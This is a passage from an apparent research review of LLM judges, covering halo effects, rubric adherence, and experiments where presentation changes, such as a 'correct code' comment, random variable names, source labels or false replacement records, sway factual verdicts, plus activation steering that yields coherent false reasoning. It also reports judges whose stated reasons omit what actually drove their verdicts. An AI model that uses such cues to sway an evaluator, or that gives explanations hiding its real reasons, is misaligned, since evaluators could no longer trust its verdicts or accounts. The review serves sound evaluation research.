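Feuer and colleagues also fitted a version with squares and products of the sub-scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. They call the higher of the two R² values schematic adherence. The remainder is the part of the overall verdict that the rubric doesn't explain:

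| Judge | Unexplained variation in overall verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

A large unexplained share means that something besides the sub-scores also affects the overall verdict, such as random noise or qualities the rubric doesn't list. That is a problem for anyone who wants the overall verdict to follow the rubric, but it isn't a sign of entanglement. If a single general impression determined all six verdicts, the sub-scores would predict the overall verdict almost perfectly. GPT-4o-mini, which adheres best to the rubric, could therefore have the strongest halo effect of the judges.

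Some of the unexplained variation could come from judges following their instructions. The prompt instructed them to weight the criteria differently for different questions, but the regression uses one set of weights for all of them. Suppose a judge bases its verdict only on correctness for half the questions and only on style for the other half, and the two sub-scores are unrelated and equally variable. The best fixed weights are then one half each, and they leave 50% of the variation unexplained, even though every verdict follows exactly from the sub-scores. If the two sub-scores had a correlation of 0.93 across answers, the same shifting weights would leave only 3.5% unexplained, because it would hardly matter which one the judge used.

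The criteria can be nearly interchangeable and still fail to predict the overall verdict, most likely because single verdicts are noisy and averaging reduces that noise. When Feuer and colleagues applied the regression to the benchmark's final ratings, which pool many verdicts on each model, the linear version explained 99.8% of the variation. Criteria can therefore look almost identical when compared across models, and much less so across individual answers. Unreadable replies may also add to DeepSeek's unexplained variation. In its two runs without reasoning, the researchers couldn't extract about 13% and 17% of its verdicts and recorded them as ties.

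### What a judge without errors would score

The Arena-Hard work lacks a comparison with a judge that is always right. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) supplies one, using 210 short answers to 15 science questions, constructed so that the correct verdicts were known from the start. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5 decided which of them each answer contained. Zhu then calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, a standard measure of how strongly yes-or-no scores go together. On the 180 answers with readable output, it was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore have produced almost the same coefficient, so Haiku's 0.522 should not be read on its own as a fact about Haiku.

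The match was partly luck. Haiku got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, almost always by crediting an answer with a claim it didn't make. Random errors at those rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors tended to fall on the same questions and answers, which raised it back to 0.52. A halo effect would produce clusters like these, since a judge with a good impression of an answer might be lenient about several of its claims at once. A badly worded checklist would too, and five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors.

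In simulations, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. The same problem could affect the 2025 Arena-Hard study, which counts a similar coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, towards the validity of a judge's scores. Zhu accepts that comparing judges on one fixed benchmark removes the influence of the answers, but notes that the most consistent judge may not be the most accurate, because clustered errors can raise alpha.

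Repeating the test doesn't solve this either. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined 21 judges. Two of them, both in commercial use, gave highly repeatable verdicts (test–retest reliability above 0.95) that depended heavily on which answer came first in the prompt. A judge with a stable halo effect would likewise give the same wrong scores every time.

### Halo after allowing for real quality

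Researchers who study human raters can remove some of the deserved correlation between sub-scores by predicting each score from the quality of the work, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion, then examining what is left over. *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit that Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli released in August 2026, applied this method to 12 LLM judges and 2,377 student essays. The judges included six Claude models, from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, and models from Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The essays included 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, with scores on five criteria. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had scored each essay.

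Suppose the statistical model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 points on each of the five criteria, and the judge gives it 160 on each. The residuals, the actual scores minus the predicted ones, are all +40, as if the judge liked the essay more than expected. A judge that assessed the criteria separately would more often score above the prediction on one criterion and below it on another. Sunkavalli's halo statistic is the average correlation between residuals on different criteria. It is zero if a judge's deviation on one criterion doesn't help predict its deviation on another.

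The correlations between each judge's sub-scores were much lower after controlling for essay quality. On the Brazilian essays, the raw sub-scores had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. The residuals left after controlling for quality had correlations of 0.15 to 0.49, with a mean of 0.264.

Sunkavalli preregistered a prediction that the judges' halo would exceed that of trained people by more than 0.10. The human figures came from the two ASAP essay sets with scores for separate traits. Halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 for the raters of one set and 0.26 for those of the other, with a pooled value of 0.148. The judges' mean passed the threshold by 0.016. But the judges scored Portuguese essays on one rubric and the people scored English essays on another, so the difference could have come from the essays or the rubrics.

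After an independent reviewer raised this problem, Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the same ASAP essays as the human raters, on the same traits, and put everyone's scores into a single analysis for each set. The result reversed:

| Essay set | Halo of the AI judges | Halo of the two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

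On set 7, no judge showed more halo than either person. On set 8, two judges fell between the two people and the rest were below both.

These results don't establish that AI judges have less halo than people. The human raters' figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 between the two analyses, although their scores hadn't changed. A plausible reason is that the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores, and 11 of the 13 scorers in the second analysis were AI judges. If the judges share an opinion of an essay and a person disagrees, all of that person's scores deviate in the same direction, which the statistic counts as halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to people, as the first may have been to the judges. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved until someone registers and runs a replication on matched essays, and admits that a result in the other direction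 might not have prompted the extra check.

This null result matters because a judge's correlated sub-scores do not, on their own, show that a trained person would do better. Showing that requires human scores for the same work, on the same rubric, in the same analysis, and the Arena-Hard studies do not compare their sub-score correlations with any such scores. When trained people scored separate traits in the ASAP essays, their raw sub-scores had average correlations of 0.54 to 0.74, high enough to raise suspicion if a judge had produced them. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence that judges can tell criteria apart. It found that each of four criteria for summaries had its own set of patterns in two judges' internal activations.

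The judges' halo is still a concern, because scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved it, which suggests that much of it came from the judging procedure and not from the essays. The audit concerns the quality of student writing. For factual claims, halo might well be weaker when a judge can easily check the claim and stronger when it has to guess.

### When the labels are entangled too

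Using human scores as the standard has its own problem, because annotators may not have judged correctness separately from other qualities. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators score chatbot responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Across the 21,362 responses in the final dataset, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943 with correctness, compared with 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity. The helpfulness and correctness labels therefore share about 89% of their variance, which leaves little that is specific to correctness. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report the same 0.94 correlation for correctness in the sample they gave to LLM judges in September 2026.

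In the original HelpSteer dataset, which used weaker models, the correlation was 0.853. Wang and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for the difference, which is that nearly all the responses in HelpSteer2 are coherent, so whether a response is helpful now depends mostly on whether it is right. If so, truth is influencing approval, as it should. The definition of "correctness" probably also contributes to the correlation, because it covers missing facts as well as wrong ones, and an answer with missing facts is less helpful.

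But the correlation of 0.943 is a little too high to be explained only by a real overlap between correctness and helpfulness. Two annotators' correctness scores for the same response agree at about 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the figure for helpfulness is almost identical. If a label averages the scores of three such annotators, its reliability is roughly (3 × 0.79) / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92. Two labels with that reliability and unrelated errors shouldn't have a correlation above 0.92, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing. The higher correlation implies that the errors are related, so that an annotator who scores a response too high for one quality tends to do so for the other.

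This rough calculation doesn't show which score influenced which. An annotator may have rated a response's facts too generously because they liked it, which is entanglement. Or they may have missed a factual mistake and so rated the response both correct and helpful, which is an ordinary error that affects both scores.

Labels like these can mislead a developer who uses them to test a judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had four judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, score the HelpSteer2 responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement with the correctness label was only 0.16 to 0.30, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 for verbosity. The judges may have checked the facts while the label recorded general helpfulness, in which case a better fact-checker could agree with the label less. Rao and Callison-Burch describe their account of such labelling habits as exploratory,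 and the results for coherence and complexity are a reason to doubt that it applies here. Agreement on those was also no higher than 0.33, though their labels don't follow helpfulness closely. The judges may just read most of the scales differently from the annotators.

Training on such labels is riskier than testing with them. Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict all five scores separately, partly to keep the models from treating length as quality. This can work for verbosity, whose label is nearly unrelated to helpfulness, but it can't do much for correctness, because a model that outputs its helpfulness prediction as the correctness score will almost always be close to the label. The developer then has a correctness score that adds little information to the helpfulness score, and the usual accuracy figures wouldn't show the problem.

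### An examination with official marks

Better evidence would come from a case where experts had carefully marked each criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) comes close, using the entrance examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public contract disputes. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, each wrote a legal judgment on the examination case. The official examining committee marked all three judgments, and then GPT-4o marked them using criteria from the official documentation and a copy of the correct legal analysis.

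| Marks | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (out of 30): committee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of legal provisions (out of 30): GPT-4o | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Style and language (out of 10): committee | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Style and language (out of 10): GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total (out of 100): committee | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Total (out of 100): GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |

The committee and GPT-4o gave the two stronger scripts nearly the same scores for language, but their scores for law were almost as far apart as the scale allows. The committee found misapplied provisions and citations of provisions that don't exist. Karp and colleagues report that the scripts at first gave even the committee members the impression of legally valid judgments.

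GPT-4o may have approved bad law because the prose was good, or it may have been lenient in general. Leniency is the simpler explanation, since GPT-4o gave all three scripts almost the same high mark on nearly everything. Bielik's script also counts against the first explanation. The committee gave it 3 out of 10 for language and found it too terse to understand, yet GPT-4o gave it 28 out of 30 for its use of the law. But GPT-4o also gave it 8 out of 10 for language, so it may have judged the prose equally good in all three scripts. The marks are too similar across the three scripts to show which explanation is right.

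The study is stronger evidence that checking some of a judge's scores can fail to reveal problems with others. GPT-4o's marks for vocabulary and clarity matched the committee's exactly on all three scripts, so a developer who checked only those marks would have had no warning that its marks for the law were inaccurate. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a leading model of late 2026 might mark the scripts much more accurately.

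### Two judges with the same scorecard

Collecting more scorecards wouldn't fill this gap, because two different judges can produce statistically identical ones. Suppose half of a large batch of answers are polished and half are plain, and that 80% of the polished answers and 20% of the plain ones are true. One judge knows all the facts and passes exactly the true answers. Another knows nothing and passes a random 80% of the polished answers and a random 20% of the plain ones. For both judges, the correlation between polish and the factual verdict is 0.6, and no one could tell the judges apart from their style and correctness scores alone.

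An answer key would expose the ignorant judge here, because that judge passes many false answers. But as the Polish examination illustrates, a key wouldn't always show why a judge fails. Finding out why requires testing the judge on a polished and a plain version of the same false claim.

Even this test is not enough on its own, because a judge that passes everything would also treat the two versions alike. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and must change when a small edit does. Judges that did well on the first condition averaged 0.945 on it but only 0.319 on the second.

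## Experiments that change the presentation and leave the facts alone

Several groups ran experiments in 2025 and 2026 that changed how an answer was presented but kept its claims the same. Only some of these groups asked their judges whether the answer was factually correct. The others asked for a preference or a quality score, which can reasonably depend on how well an answer is written.

### Truth and polish, separately and in conflict

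The linear model F = aT + bQ + error suggests three comparisons, shown here with the plain and polished answers about sunlight:

| What changes | Comparison | Expected difference in factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the presentation | Polished "12 minutes" minus plain "12 minutes" | b |
| Only the truth | Plain "8 minutes" minus plain "12 minutes" | a |
| Both, in opposite directions | Plain "8 minutes" minus polished "12 minutes" | a − b |

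The comparison in the last row directly tests what a judge does when truth and polish conflict. If the model were exactly right, the other two comparisons would predict its result. It is still worth running because real judges may not fit the model. For example, polish might help false answers more than true ones.

A fair test also needs a control, usually a neutral paraphrase, because rewording alone can shift a judge's score. Someone also has to check that the rewrites keep the content. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers, used software to rate each rewritten paper's factual consistency with the original, and the ratings ranged from 0.895 to 0.982. One of its sample rewrites shows why it is hard to keep the content the same. In the confident version, the validity of an experiment "rests on" two properties, and in the cautious version it "appears to rest on" them.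 The cautious sentence claims less and is therefore more likely to be true, so a judge that treats the two differently may be responding correctly to a difference in meaning.

### Style and substance in research ideas

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) made all three comparisons with judges of research ideas. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and used DeepSeek-V3 to produce 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, making the text wordier, grander or more confident. Others changed the substance by removing supporting content ("hollow"), adding a logical weakness ("flawed") or adding real substance ("enriched"). Mixed versions included hollow or flawed ideas in persuasive language. The judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity.

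With S as the judge's score for one version of an idea, the style bias index is

SBI = average of |(S_restyled − S_plain) − (S_paraphrase − S_plain)|

The plain score cancels out, so the index is just the average distance between the scores of a restyled idea and a neutral paraphrase of it. The substance recognition rate is how often a judge gives the better of two versions a higher score, for example the plain version over the flawed one. The adversarial win rate is how often a strong idea in plain language outscores a weak idea in persuasive language. A judge that guessed would get about 0.5 on both rates if it never gave ties, and a judge that gave every idea the same score would get 0. When the judges saw only the ideas, without any background literature, the results were:

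| Judge | Style bias (lower is better) | Substance recognition (higher is better) | Adversarial win rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| OpenReviewer | 0.494 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B | 0.478 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Qwen3.5-4B had the second-highest style bias, but it still preferred the strong, plain idea 94% of the time. In the linear model, its b was fairly large, but its a was larger. Qwen3.5-27B was much less sensitive to style and much worse at telling good ideas from bad ones.

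A low style bias can also be a sign that a model judges poorly overall. When Ji and colleagues gave OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on scientific reviewing, papers from the idea's field along with the idea, its style bias fell to 0.078, but its substance recognition and adversarial win rate both fell to exactly 0. It was presumably giving almost every idea the same score. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a similar but smaller decline when it received papers retrieved for each particular idea. Its style bias fell from 0.487 to 0.202, its substance recognition from 0.76 to 0.40 and its adversarial win rate from 0.75 to 0.42.

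Prompting the judges to take style into account barely helped. Giving them a description of each idea's style, written by a small model trained for the purpose, helped more. With these descriptions, the four general-purpose judges (all except OpenReviewer and AI-Scientist) averaged 0.759 on substance recognition and 0.899 on adversarial win rate, though their style bias was still 0.501.

The design is a good template for studying fact-checking, but the judges gave quality scores, not factual verdicts. Clarity, the score that style affected most (by 1.185 points), is supposed to depend on presentation. The average style bias of the four general-purpose judges was 0.566, and if the clarity figure covers the same judges and settings, the average for the other four criteria was only about 0.41. The bias index also ignores the direction of a change, so random variation increases it, and it can't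 show whether hype raises or lowers an idea's scores. Human checkers thought that about 93% of a sample of rewrites preserved the substance, but only 87.5% of the most heavily hyped ones did.

### Factual verdicts that change when the answer doesn't

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran the experiment closest to ordinary fact-checking, in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They had models answer questions and record their step-by-step reasoning. Ten judges then assessed the same answers with and without the reasoning, replying "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. These replies are factual verdicts, although "uncertain" covers both doubt and rejection.

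On 500 factual questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, only 23.2% of the answers from Qwen3-8B were right. As a judge of those answers, Qwen3-8B itself passed 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went the other way, from 43.0% to 18.8%. Pass rates mix true and false answers, so the next table separates them, using the error rates that Tu and colleagues report:

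| Judge | False answers accepted, without → with reasoning | True answers accepted, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 90% → 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

The weak judges became more lenient towards all answers, especially false ones. Tu and colleagues describe the strong judges as more selective, but "stricter" might be more accurate. Claude's verdicts were right 84.0% of the time with the reasoning and 75.8% without it, but a judge could reach 76.8% by rejecting every answer, because 76.8% of the answers were false. The gap between Claude's acceptance rates for true and false answers shrank from 62 to 48 percentage points. Among the three strong judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at separating true from false by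 this measure, with its gap growing from 46 to 52 points.

A more persuasive source swayed even strict judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, all six judges tested became more lenient. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the false answers on their own and 87% when they came with the reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure rose from 12% to 63%.

Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning misled the judges because it was plausible and well structured. That could well be part of the explanation, but showing the reasoning changes more than the presentation, because the reasoning also contains claims. A judge that can't answer the question itself has some reason to update on an argument for an answer, as a person would.

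A follow-up experiment comes closer to changing the presentation alone. Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of the reasoning, about facts such as the freezing point of water and the number of bones in the human body. The answer and the rest of the reasoning stayed the same, but the pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% for Qwen3-8B, from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o and from 24.4% to 1.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Since 44.8% of these answers were right, DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly every correct one. Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate changed little (97.2% to 92.8%). The same sentences usually lowered pass rates less when they came at the end of the reasoning, where GPT-4o still passed 39.2% of answers.

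Tu and colleagues call this a disruption of fluency, though the inserted sentences are fluent and disrupt the coherence of the whole instead. The bones in the human body have no bearing on when Toyota came to the United States, so this is fairly direct evidence of entanglement. In partial defence of the judges, a model that starts talking about bones for no reason may be malfunctioning, and its answers may deserve less trust. The judges also had to reply in one word, and might have done better if allowed to reason first.

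Judges of computer code had that opportunity in Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, and irrelevant changes still affected their verdicts. The researchers collected 2,000 programs that people had submitted to a programming contest, half of them correct, and asked judges to reason step by step about whether each program did its task. Whether code works is a question of fact, so this too is a factual verdict. One change replaced every variable name, such as "total_sum", with 24 random letters. Another added the comment "correct code" at the top. Neither affects what a program does. These are the shares of wrong Python programs that the judges accepted:

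| Judge | Original program | Random variable names | "Correct code" comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 44.6% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 18.1% | 41.9% |

The judges also accepted more of the correct programs after these changes, so they had become more likely to judge any program correct. But when a comment misdescribed the task, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs fell from 84.7% to 60.5%.

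It is surprising that random names help, since people find such code harder to read. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judges may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Alternatively, losing meaningful names may make bugs harder for a judge to find, and a judge that finds no bug marks the program correct. That would be a smaller a, not a larger b. But in a further test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, leniency increased with the length of the names. Losing meaningful names can't explain that trend, because 24 random letters carry no less meaning than two, although longer names might also make the program harder to follow.

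Meaningless complexity had a less consistent effect. Adding one unused function changed verdicts in no clear direction across the judges. Moon and colleagues tested several unused functions only on Gemini 2.0 Flash and only in Python. In that test, the share of wrong programs accepted rose from 36.5% to 50.3% with four functions and 55.1% with six, though the added length alone might be responsible. Having the judge write test cases before its verdict reduced some of the effects but didn't remove them. With random names, Gemini's acceptance of wrong programs still rose by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 11.7 under the original prompt.

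The models tested as code judges were all released in early 2025 or earlier, and nobody has shown that the leading models of late 2026 make the same mistakes. A model that can run the program also doesn't need to rely on variable names to judge it.

### Labels, records and the reasons judges give

An even smaller change is to add a label and leave the answer itself alone. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers, labeled each answer with its source or date, and then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of explanatory answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950, and 42 times after the swap. The same swap moved Gemini's choices by 16 percentage points. GPT-4o also preferred answers labeled as coming from an "expert" to those labeled as coming from an "unknown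 source", by 18 points.

The prompt asked which response was better "considering correctness and clarity", so this was an overall preference. The date might also be a reasonable clue to correctness, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could be outdated. That reason applies less to short stories, where GPT-4o still favoured the 2025 label by 16 points and Gemini by 4. The other authorship labels (human, language model or unknown) moved choices between stories by 4 to 22 points. They moved choices between explanatory answers by only 3 to 7 points, which could be due to chance with 100 pairs.

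The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels. They cited qualities of the text, such as clarity and completeness, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students cited the instructor's accent. The format may have encouraged this because it listed the choice before the reason, so a judge following that order decided before explaining. But a developer who relied on those explanations to find out what affected the verdicts would have missed the labels.

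Checking a judge's stated reason can still be useful. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges whether an answer cited a document that was still in force. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that specify how the internet works, because the publisher records exactly which ones replace which. A judge that objected to an outdated citation got credit only if its stated reason was that the document had been replaced.

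In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the citations but not the documents. It objected to all 24 outdated citations but gave the right reason for only 11. Conventional scoring, which counts every objection, would have given it a success rate of 100%. Counting only objections made for the right reason gave 46%. The two scores were nearly the same once the judges could read the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 objected to 46 of 48 outdated citations and gave the right reason every time. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 38 and gave the right reason for 37.

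A judge can give the right reason without having checked anything. For 42 of 48 outdated citations, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly said that the cited document had been replaced. Shah and colleagues then changed the date in the question to one before the replacement existed, which made the same answers correct, but Qwen still falsely objected to the document's validity in 43 of them. It seems to have been reacting to old documents in general. A matched question with a different date can detect this problem, which scoring the judge's stated reasons can't.

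The main experiment also gave the judges a line from a record of replacements, some of which Shah and colleagues had deliberately removed. For 24 outdated citations, the record therefore wrongly listed the document as "in force", although the judges could still see both documents. The number of outdated citations that each judge caught depended heavily on how the prompt presented this line:

| Judge | Documents only | With record | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
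|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

These models are among the most recent in any of the experiments, and their factual verdicts changed a great deal. But a record of replacements, unlike polish, is evidence, and trusting one that looks official is defensible. The labels also gave the judges real information about the record's reliability. So this is better evidence that judges defer to authority than that liking an answer makes them believe it. Shah and colleagues also cite work in which false assurances from software tools led AI code auditors to miss problems.

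The judges don't seem to have weighed the record against the documents, though. When the record carried a label or warning, GPT-5.5 caught the outdated citations again but also went back to objecting to some valid ones. It wrongly objected to 10 of 48 older documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced, compared with none when it trusted the record and 8 when it had no record.

The judges rarely mentioned the conflict between the record and the documents. All 23 of Gemini's misses were approvals without objection. When Shah and colleagues added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of possible reasons, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 citations, GPT-5.5 for two, Gemma for three and Claude for none. The answer format therefore partly explains why Gemini hadn't mentioned the conflict. The same might be true in the label experiment, where the judges that didn't mention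 the labels could give any reason but were not prompted to consider the labels.

### When wording or truth makes little difference

Polish matters less when the judge can see the evidence. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on claims from scientific papers. Each model had to give a factual verdict on whether a table or figure supported a claim. The dataset's creators had made the false cases by altering the table or figure, not the claim, so true and false claims didn't differ in style.

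Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the claims and measured how often in ten runs each judge called a claim supported. Correcting the grammar or improving the fluency of false claims changed that rate by less than 3 percentage points for every judge. Rewriting claims to impress reviewers had little effect on false claims and made several judges slightly less likely to accept true ones, by 6.5 points in the largest case.

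Cautious wording had a clearer effect, making all 11 judges more likely to accept false claims, by 2.4 to 9.0 percentage points. Some of this increase may be legitimate, since "approximately 46.6%" is easier to satisfy than "46.6%". The rewrites also sometimes changed the meaning. In a sample covering four types of rewriting, annotators judged that about 82% of the rewrites kept the original meaning, but they often disagreed about which ones did.

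The weakest judge, InternVL3-2B, called 84% of true claims and 81% of false ones supported, so it could barely tell them apart, yet better grammar and fluency hardly affected it. This doesn't fit the obvious explanation that judges with good evidence don't need to rely on style. Judges that have to guess may be more likely to rely on polish, but apparently they don't always do so. The changes were also mild, since correcting the grammar of a single sentence is a much smaller intervention than adding a page of reasoning.

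De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, found some evidence of a similar effect in people. They collected 2,400 judgments of claims worded plainly or with additions such as an appeal to authority or consensus. The wording affected how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038), but had no reliable effect for true ones. It seemed to matter only to people who said they knew the topic well. One would expect the opposite if raters rely on presentation when they have to guess. This last result is shaky, because the researchers compared each wording with chance rather than with the plain version.

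Conversely, the truth of a statement could affect a score that should ignore it. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested this with facts about Czech and Slovak topics. They gave nine models structured data to turn into sentences. Some of the data was true, some contained wrong names or dates that the researchers had swapped in, and some was about fictional things. A judge then scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the data. If the data dates the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, a faithful sentence gives that date, even though the battle took place in 1620.

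With Kimi K3 as the judge, the average score was 4.49 for true data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for false data. These differences are tiny on a five-point scale. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same sentences, the gap between true and false data was larger, at 0.177, but its scores agreed less well with human annotators' scores. The experiment bears on entanglement only indirectly, because a faithfulness score is neither an overall preference nor a judgment of whether a sentence is true of the world.

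The truth of the data may have influenced the judges even though the gaps in the scores are small. The scores also depend on the models that wrote the sentences, and the effects of the judges and the writers could cancel out. On 648 sentences that people also scored, Kimi K3 was more generous than the people by 0.35 points when the data was true and by 0.16 when it was false. This difference of 0.19 in favour of true data is almost four times the gap in the main results. The sample deliberately included many poor sentences, so the same difference may not apply to the whole dataset.

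The judges also often misclassified the sentences. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them directly which were true, Kimi K3 classified 44% of the true sentences as false, and DeepSeek classified 45% of the false ones as true. The researchers had chosen local facts because models were less likely to have memorised them. A judge can hardly favour true statements it doesn't recognise as true, so the effect might be larger for well-known facts.

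## What models' internal activations show about good and true

Researchers can examine an open-weight model's activations while it judges, to look for how an impression of quality affects its factual verdicts. Scores alone can't show this. If the model represented "this is good" and "this is true" in the same way, that would be a plausible mechanism for entanglement.

### Reading and changing activations

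A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers often examine the activations of the prompt's last token, because they contain much of the information that determines the model's reply.

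The first principal component of a set of points is the direction in this space along which they are most spread out. Researchers can find it without labels, so they have to work out afterwards what the points at each end have in common. A statement's projection is a single number that gives its position along such a direction.

A probe learns from labeled examples, such as statements marked true or false. If it can tell from a model's activations which statements are true, the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use that information in its answers.

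Steering tests whether a direction can influence a model's output. The researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. Ablation removes the direction from the activations to test whether the model was relying on it.

### One axis for values, words and simple facts

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest claim that models merge good and true. The researchers had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reply "A" for support or "B" for opposition to 134 statements on contested topics, for example that abortion should be legal, chosen so that it would support about half. They computed the first principal component of the last-token activations at each layer, then did the same with replies on a scale from 0 to 9. The components from the two reply formats were most alike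 at layer 28 of 48, so they used that layer. A statement's position on the component there had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's choice.

Lu and colleagues then derived two more axes in the same way. For the word axis, the model classified 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. For the statement axis, it classified 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", as right or wrong. Projections onto the value axis correlated at 0.964 with those onto the word axis and at 0.995 with those onto the statement axis. The researchers call the common dimension the valence-assent axis, since it seems to combine valence (how good something is) with assent to factual claims.

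To test its influence, they steered the model with

h ← h + aV

where h is the activations at the chosen layer, V is the axis from the value statements, and a is the strength of the push. A positive a pushes towards support. They kept a within the range where the model's average support rose steadily with a, so as not to break the model.

One test used 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The model had to write out its reasoning before answering, and without steering it got 83% right. Steering it towards the wrong answer made it wrong more often, and its reasoning tended to change with the answer. On a question about toads and frogs, the model wrote about their differences when steered towards "no" and about their belonging to the same biological group when steered towards "yes". In a similar test with alphabetical order, the model justified putting "ice"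 before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h".

Lu and colleagues call these cases coherent hallucinations, meaning false reasons that fit the answer. Other steered replies gave correct reasons and then contradicted them. An LLM judge, DeepSeek R1, sorted the replies by scoring their factual correctness and logic separately. Using a model for this is a slight weakness, because the study tests whether models can keep judgements apart. But the judge's scores agreed well with those of human experts on 120 samples (0.87 for facts and 0.83 for logic, where 1 is perfect).

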